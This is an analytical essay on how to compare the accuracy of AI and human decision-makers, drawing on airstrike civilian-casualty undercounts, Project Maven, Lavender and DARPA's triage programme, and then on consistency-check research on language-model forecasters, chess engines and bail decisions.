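*The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) describes how the American-led coalition against Islamic State (ISIS) assessed its strikes in Iraq. Pilots and other officials studied video of the aftermath for signs of civilians. When outsiders reported deaths, staff tried to match the report to the strike log, then reviewed footage and other records. They rejected the vast majority of these reports, most often because the log showed no strike at that time and place. The coalition did not routinely send investigators to the site, citing access and security.

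Aerial footage can lead to a mistaken strike and then hide the mistake. In September 2015, the coalition bombed the Mosul homes of Basim Razzo and his brother, killing four members of their family. A drone had filmed the property for a total of 95 minutes over three days. The coalition saw no women or children outdoors and took this as support for its belief that the property was an ISIS headquarters, although women in the city rarely left the house under ISIS rule. It then published a video of the strike with a caption saying that it showed the destruction of a car-bomb factory.

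About a month later, an internal assessment found that the strike had probably killed civilians, but the coalition left them out of its public count for more than a year. Anyone who used the public record during that time to measure human accuracy would have scored the decision as correct.

### Visiting every site

Between April 2016 and June 2017, Khan and Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. For their main sample, they chose three areas and visited all 103 sites that aircraft had struck there while ISIS was in control. If they had visited only the sites of reported deaths, they would have overstated how often strikes kill civilians. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and traces of ISIS, compared satellite images, and checked each reported death with local officials.

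They found that one strike in five had killed a civilian. By the coalition's figures, 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq had done so, or one in 157. The rate they found was 31 times as high.

The Iraqi air force had carried out some of the 103 strikes, so coalition analysts compared the locations with their own log.

| Sites | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
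|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 (20%) | At least 21 |
| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 (23%) | At least 54 |
| Whole sample | 103 | About one in five | 75 |

The factor of 31 is imprecise because the strictest group had only 30 strikes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%, though even 10% would be about 15 times the official rate. The official figure also covers strikes in open country, where there are fewer civilians to hit, while the sample came from built-up areas. On the other hand, the sample left out western Mosul, where the fighting may have killed the most civilians. A comparison within the surveyed areas avoids these problems and shows an equally stark gap. The coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths, according to Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview with Khan and Gopal by a group that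 monitors civilian harm.

Witnesses may also call a dead fighter a civilian. The coalition's former commander, Stephen Townsend, argued that critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources. This objection is weaker against a survey that included searching the rubble and checking deaths with Iraqi officials. Khan adds that the interviewees tended to favour the government, because those were the people allowed to return.

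About a third of the deadly strikes seem to have killed civilians who were near an ISIS target. In about half, Khan and Gopal could find no ISIS target nearby. A count of civilian deaths therefore combines deaths that a commander may have foreseen and accepted with deaths from strikes that hit the wrong place.

### What undercounting does to the human baseline

A comparison between AI and people needs a figure for how often people go wrong. If it comes from official records, then

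recorded rate = true rate × share of harmful strikes that are recorded

If 20% of strikes in Iraq killed civilians, the official rate of 0.6% means the coalition recorded only about 3% of the harmful strikes. Suppose an AI system halves the true rate to 10%, while better investigations raise the recorded share to 12%. The recorded rate doubles to 1.2%, and the AI appears to have made things worse. If the AI instead doubles the true rate to 40%, but the army cuts its investigators and records only 1% of harmful strikes, the recorded rate falls to 0.4%.

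DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that in 2025 the US command for Africa stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

The size of the undercount also depends on whether one counts deaths or incidents. The official American review of 2025 accepted 153 civilian deaths in three incidents in Yemen, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars had counted at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents. The military's total was about two thirds of Airwars' for deaths but only a tenth for incidents. In one of the three incidents, the military counted more deaths than Airwars did, so outside monitors can miss deaths too.

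These records would also be poor training data, because an AI trained on them could treat a house like Razzo's as an example of a correct target.

### Project Maven and the soldiers

Project Maven is an American military programme, begun in 2017, that uses AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage and satellite images. Its main software, the Maven Smart System, also helps staff choose targets, and people make the final decision. Comparisons with people are rare, but press reports in 2024 described tests in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps.

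The tests at least compared the AI with the right kind of people. But the published percentages don't come with an explanation of who decided what each picture showed, how the testers chose the pictures, or how long the analysts had. Human accuracy is hard to measure precisely even in simpler tasks. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) cites three experiments on one set of handwritten digits that found human error rates of 2.5%, 1.51% and 2.37%.

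Other figures for Maven look contradictory. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, says more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. These numbers may measure different things. As in content moderation, software can have high recall but low precision, finding most of the vehicles while also marking many rocks and sheds. Performance also depends on conditions. Soldiers told Probasco (2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*) that changing weather had made one algorithm perform worse.

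These figures are all old, and more recent claims are mostly about speed. Probasco reports that a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war team of more than 2,000. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson's estimate that adding language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. Neither figure shows whether the targets were right. Greater speed can also increase total harm even if accuracy improves. For example, a 5% error rate on 1,000 targets would produce 50 mistakes, while a 2% error rate on 5,000 would produce 100.

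A correct detection can also end in a disputed strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. In a test of object recognition, the detection would count as a success whoever was in the vehicle.

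### Before and after AI

Shabibi also compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports Airwars's figures, from which the deaths per strike are calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
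| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance.

The comparison also can't separate Maven's effect from the effects of other changes. Earlier in 2017, the Trump administration had loosened a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and had let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. According to Kraus, the special forces who first received Maven in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it, so some of the strikes "after Maven" may not have involved it. Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm is fair, but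 the figures are not good evidence that it increased harm either.

The war with Iran offers even less to compare. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes there, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), so hardly any were made without AI.

One of the war's first strikes hit a school in Minab and killed at least 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts as well as too much reliance on AI, so the headline is too simple. Outdated intelligence also led people to bomb the Razzo family, without any reported help from AI. A review of one disaster can show what went wrong, but not whether people or AI would make such mistakes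 more often.

### The 90% figure for Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The report relied on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence, according to The Conversation. About two weeks into the war, according to a passage reposted by iSideWith, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time, and the army then approved its use on a large scale.

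If this account is right, a random sample of several hundred gives a margin of error of only a few percentage points. The weakness is that the army's own staff judged whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, probably from intelligence files rather than an independent investigation. If the files were wrong about someone, the staff and the system could make the same mistake. "Affiliation" may also be broader than the legal category of people an army may attack. Abraham's sources said that the system sometimes marked people who had only a loose connection to militants.

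The sample contained only people whom Lavender had selected, so it can't show how many militants the system missed. The report also doesn't give an error rate for analysts working without Lavender. The system's 10% error rate would be double theirs if they were wrong about 5% of the people they selected, and half theirs if they were wrong about 20%. In either case, 10,000 selections with 90% accuracy would include 1,000 people wrongly marked. The accuracy figure also doesn't measure how analysts weighed harm to a target's family and neighbours.

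Human review could in principle catch many of the errors. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes a scheme in which an attack proceeds only if both the operator and the machine judge that the target is not protected. If each wrongly clears 10% of protected people and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly clear only 1%. But one source in the excerpt published by Longreads (2024) said reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. Such a check would leave the error rate among men close to 10%.

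The Israeli military disputed the report. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully judge such claims without access to the systems. Israel has not published the internal check's sample or criteria, so the reported 90% figure remains unconfirmed.

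### Could machines follow the laws of war better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until it is surer of its target. It has no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It could combine information from many sensors faster than a person, and it could record violations that soldiers might cover up. Arkin compares such a machine with people, who commit war crimes in every war, and doesn't claim that it would be perfect.

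Some of the people who built Maven hold a similar view. Kraus quotes one team member, who had seen American forces fire on their own side, as saying, "The machine can't be worse than a human." A Google engineer who opposed the project replied that people always say it will save lives but "don't really specify how".

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey and other critics answer that machines can't reliably distinguish civilians from fighters, because whether someone is a civilian depends on context and intention as well as appearance. They add that weighing civilian lives against military advantage takes human judgment. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon, an objection that would apply even if the weapon made fewer mistakes than humans do.

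Better technology could weaken the objection about telling people apart, and Arkin's argument is partly a prediction that it will. But his claim compares machines with humans, so it needs an accurate measure of human performance. The Iraq survey suggests that humans perform much worse than official records imply, which makes it easier for a machine to do better. The survey also suggests that fear and anger were not the main problem in that air war. Many of the deadly strikes with no target nearby seem to have followed from poor or outdated intelligence, and a machine without those emotions could make the same mistakes if it were given the same information.

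Experiments can test parts of the argument. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the United States Military Academy and the general public identified aircraft and then received advice, some of it wrong. The researchers counted how often participants abandoned their own answer for incorrect AI advice, using only the rounds in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They could tell which advice was incorrect because each aircraft's type was known. No army has published a comparable test in which humans and AI judge the status of the same individuals and investigators on the ground then establish who was right.

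### Triage without a right answer

The American defence research agency DARPA has tried another approach for decisions that experts disagree on. Its In the Moment programme deals with triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first, rather than targeting. In announcing the programme, DARPA (2022) explained that two experienced leaders in the same situation may reasonably choose differently. The programme therefore compares an algorithm's choices with those of people whom others trust.

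Researchers first try to measure the attributes that shape a trusted person's decisions. Other teams then build algorithms that match those attributes (DARPA, 2023). The result is a number called an alignment score. The programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the algorithm (Turek, 2024).

In ten hypothetical scenarios, a medic can treat only one of two casualties. One medic always picks the person most likely to be saved, and another always picks the person with the worst injuries. They make the same choice in four scenarios. An algorithm that always matches the first medic agrees with her 100% of the time and with the second medic 40% of the time. Comparing these rates shows whose priorities the algorithm follows, which is useful to know when nobody can prove either medic wrong.

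Agreement with the first medic doesn't show that more patients would live. An algorithm that copies the medic's mistakes will still score 100%, as would one that copies an expert panel's mistakes. Real outcomes would reveal some of these mistakes, but in a simulated emergency the person who wrote the scenario decides who would have survived. Willingness to delegate is also a limited test, because people may trust an algorithm for making the same choices they would have made, even when those choices are bad.

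The first phase covered triage in small military units, and the second was meant to cover disasters with many casualties. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by Kitware, one of the contractors, says that the second phase instead extends the work to cybersecurity. Researchers could build a similar score for how an AI weighs civilian harm. It would show which commander's priorities the AI follows, but a court could still find that commander's decisions unlawful.

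## Testing decisions without any answer key

In its triage programme, DARPA used a trusted person's choices in place of a right answer. Researchers can also compare a decision-maker's answers with each other, which requires no such standard. Suppose someone gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. At least one of these forecasts must be wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without getting past the group stage. We can know this before the tournament is played, though we can't tell which forecast is wrong.

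In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turn this idea into a general method. They choose questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then look for answers that break that rule. Each violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong.

### Chess, forecasting and bail

The best chess programs play far better than people, so people can't say whether a program has judged a position correctly. But some pairs of positions must be equally good. If a board has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating it doesn't change how good the position is for either player. A player with only one legal move is no better or worse off after making it.

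Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that rates chess positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They rotated and mirrored 200,000 random positions without pawns, which should not change the ratings. The ratings changed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.25 for 0.6%. Leela would still beat any human player, so a decision-maker can fail these checks and be the best available.

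For forecasting, the researchers tested two OpenAI models on four rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Rewording a question should not change the answer. Forecasts of a world record can't get worse in later years. And two ways of calculating the chance that events A and B both happen must agree:

P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A)

| Share of tests with a serious violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
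|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Two ways of combining events | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These rates are now out of date. The last row also looks worse than it should beside the others, because the researchers scaled that measure so that a gap of four percentage points counted as serious, compared with 20 points in the first two rows.

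For bail, the requirement was that a worse criminal record should not make release more likely. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each of 1,560 real suspects should get bail, then made ten altered versions of each record, for example with more past crimes or with a felony in place of a lesser charge. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused the original suspect bail but granted it to a version with a worse record. The researchers think the rate was low because each file contained only a few facts, making a simple rule easy to apply. But a model can pass this check with a wrong rule, such as refusing everyone bail.

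### Does inconsistency predict error?

Consistency checks are more useful if the models that fail them most are also wrong most often. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on events that happened after the models' training data ended. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if not).

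A check on conditional probabilities predicted error well. Across the models, its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles. The rule about an event and its opposite did much worse, at 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that broke it more were, if anything, slightly more accurate. All ten checks together had a correlation of 0.62 or 0.85 on the market questions, depending on how the researchers measured violations. But the models' error rate on a general knowledge exam also had a correlation of 0.55 with the Brier score, so part of the link exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge.

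They also adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the targeted rules, but not reliably more accurate. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and a model gives it 80% and its opposite 40%. Changing these forecasts to 70% and 30% removes the contradiction but leaves both far from the truth. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers did the reverse and trained a model on real outcomes. Its rule violations fell by 15% overall, but violations of the rule about opposites rose by 46%.

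Newer models pass many of the simple checks but still fail some harder ones. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two of the simple checks. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for probabilities about future stock returns. One set of answers gave 40.00% to one range of returns, 38.33% to the next range and 81.67% to the two combined. At prices matching these probabilities, you could buy a bet that pays $1 on each of the two ranges for 78.33 cents in total, sell a bet that pays $1 on the combined range for 81.67 cents, and keep 3.34 cents whatever happened. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

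Andrews and Sarkar ranked the models by consistency, measured by how much guaranteed profit their forecasts allowed, and by accuracy, measured by their Brier scores. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, although the models differed much less in accuracy than in consistency.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether inconsistency also indicates which of a model's answers are unreliable. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a news source is careful, and an 80% probability that a report is true if the source is careful and 30% if it is careless. Its direct estimate that the report is true should then be 65% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3). On questions of this kind, the direct and calculated answers differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. In all seven models tested, larger gaps were associated with larger errors (correlations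 of 0.40 to 0.62). This association is partly arithmetic, because when two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth.

Consistency checks can also test decisions where people disagree about values, as in content moderation. Someone who puts loyalty above honesty and honesty above fairness should not put fairness above loyalty. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral choices each. The models' choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, and no model's choices did so in all 12. A model could pass this check even if most people would find its ranking repugnant.

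### Good decisions and good outcomes

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) argues that outcomes are a poor answer key for decisions even when we know them. Suppose an urn contains 60 red balls and 40 black ones, and you win a prize for guessing the colour of the next ball. Red is the right guess, but it loses 40% of the time. Over many guesses the luck averages out, but differences in information do not. Someone who glimpses each ball before guessing will win every time without reasoning any better than you. Experts could write an answer key that leaves out luck, but this is expensive, and the key would depend on which experts wrote it.

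This is a good reason not to judge someone's reasoning by outcomes alone. But a court or hospital choosing between a person and an AI also cares about what information each has, and would rightly prefer the one who has seen the ball.

Helzner instead measures how closely choices follow expected utility. Someone who maximises expected utility gives each possible result a value, weights that value by how likely she thinks the result is, and picks the option with the highest total. The study tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the model chose which of two to four insurance claims most deserved investigation. In the other, it chose between gambles that paid up to $3 depending on a draw from an urn, sometimes without knowing exactly what the urn contained.

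The measure is a number called alpha (α). If two options have expected utilities U₁ and U₂ on a scale from 0 to 1, then

odds of choosing the first = e^(α(U₁ − U₂))

When α is 0, the model picks each option half the time. If the expected utilities are 0.52 and 0.50, a model with an α of 110 picks the better option 90% of the time, and a model with an α of 52 picks it 74% of the time. These α values are close to the estimates for GPT-4o on the gambles at the lowest and highest temperature, respectively. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

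GPT-4o's α fell as the temperature rose in both tasks. Claude's α showed no clear trend, but on the insurance claims the study could have missed a fall as large as GPT-4o's. Helzner warns against using α to rank the two models by how rational they are.

A high α doesn't mean the choices are good, because the analysis infers the model's beliefs from the same choices. A model that always picked the least suspicious claims could get a high α, since the analysis could infer that it believed those claims were the most suspicious.

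### Which side knows more?

In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026), Babichenko studies a decision-maker, such as a government, that repeatedly chooses between options while a rival, such as the opposition, says what it would choose. An observer sees the choice, the rival's recommendation and the result of the chosen option. If the rival recommended a different option, nobody sees the result it would have had. One side knows everything the other knows and more, and the observer wants to work out which side that is.

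This can be impossible if both sides give only their best judgment. In one of Babichenko's examples, a safe option always pays 2, while a risky project pays 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. Three situations occur equally often.

| Government chooses | Rival recommends | Project's chance of success if the rival knows more | If the government knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | Safe option | 0% | 40% |
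| Safe option | Project | 80% | 40% |
| Project | Project | 80% | 80% |

The two sides disagree only in the second row. The government was wrong to play safe there if the rival knows more, because the project would have paid 2.6 on average, but right if the government knows more, because the project would have paid only 1.8. But the observer sees projects only from the third row, where 80% succeed whichever side knows more.

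The observer can tell which side is better informed if both sides care only about winning the test. Babichenko's main theorem is that, if they choose at the same time, there is a scoring rule under which the better-informed side can guarantee a win in the long run, whichever side it is, provided its extra information is good enough to improve decisions. With two options, the government's score goes up by the result when the two sides agree and down by the result when they disagree. The government wins if its average score is zero or more.

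Suppose one option pays 9 and the other pays 1, and chance decides which is which each time. If only the rival knows which is better, the government can do no better than toss a coin, and the rival recommends the worse option every time. Half the time the government picks the better option, disagrees with the rival and loses 9 points. Otherwise it picks the worse option, agrees with the rival and gains 1. Its average score is −4, so the rival wins.

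If only the government knows which option is better, it can pick that option one time in ten, at random. When the rival recommends the better option, the government's average score is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The average is also zero when the rival recommends the worse option, so the government wins.

Under this test, the government's winning strategy gives the public an average benefit of 1.8, when the public could have had 9 every time and a coin toss would have given it 5. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring rule that identifies the better-informed side can guarantee more than half of the benefit the decision-maker could achieve, and a coin toss already guarantees half.

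No scoring rule works in general if one side sees the other's choice before making its own. An exception is a choice between a safe option and a risky one when the rival goes first.

Some changes to the set-up avoid these problems. The observer can use only occasional decisions for the test and reward good results in the rest. The two sides can also take turns deciding, or both can forecast the result of the option chosen. For example, a judge and an algorithm could each state how likely a defendant is to return to court, and researchers could score both forecasts for everyone the judge released.

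The theorem is harder to apply to people and AI because it assumes that one side has all of the other's information. Usually neither side has all of it, since a judge sees the courtroom and an algorithm learns from thousands of past cases. Even the better-informed side may be badly informed.

### Consistent and wrong

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% never contradicts himself. A less extreme case is more worrying. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, a forecaster who gives 70% for rain and 40% for no rain contradicts herself, but she is much closer to the truth than a consistent forecaster who gives 20% and 80%. Consistency checks can reveal faults, but they can't prove on their own that one decision-maker is better than another.

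Whether AI or people look more consistent can depend on the questions. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods at various prices. A buyer contradicts herself if she picks basket A when B costs no more, and later picks B when A is cheaper. GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on a scale where 1 means no contradictions, better than people in comparable experiments. Yet a version of the same model seriously broke two of the forecasting rules more than half the time.

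Comparing how often people and AI contradict themselves on identical questions is still informative, because each contradiction means at least one answer is wrong. Suppose judges and an AI each answer 100 separate pairs of identical yes-or-no questions. If the judges contradict themselves on 20 pairs, at least 20 of their 200 answers (10%) are wrong. If the AI contradicts itself on four, at least 2% of its answers are wrong. The AI could still make more mistakes overall. But if the judges worked from the same files as the AI, private information can't explain their 20 contradictions.

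A fair comparison must also present the questions to people and AI in the same way. Andrews and Sarkar nearly eliminated one model's contradictions by asking 14 related questions together instead of in separate sessions. Irrelevant remarks, such as a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, made the contradictions up to about ten times worse. An AI can answer each question in a new session, but people remember their earlier answers, so researchers would have to spread related questions over several weeks or hide them among others. They should also repeat some questions unchanged, to distinguish random errors from persistent contradictions.

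Researchers must look equally hard for faults in the AI and in people. In the chess study, a search designed to find failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random testing did. If researchers search for an AI's weaknesses but give people randomly chosen questions, the AI will look worse than it should.

The test also has to catch anyone who could pass while ignoring the facts. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies several of the rules, so some cases should differ in ways that ought to change the answer. Some questions should also have known answers. The evidence that inconsistent forecasters are less accurate comes from comparing language models with each other, so a judge and an AI that contradict themselves equally often could still make very different numbers of mistakes.
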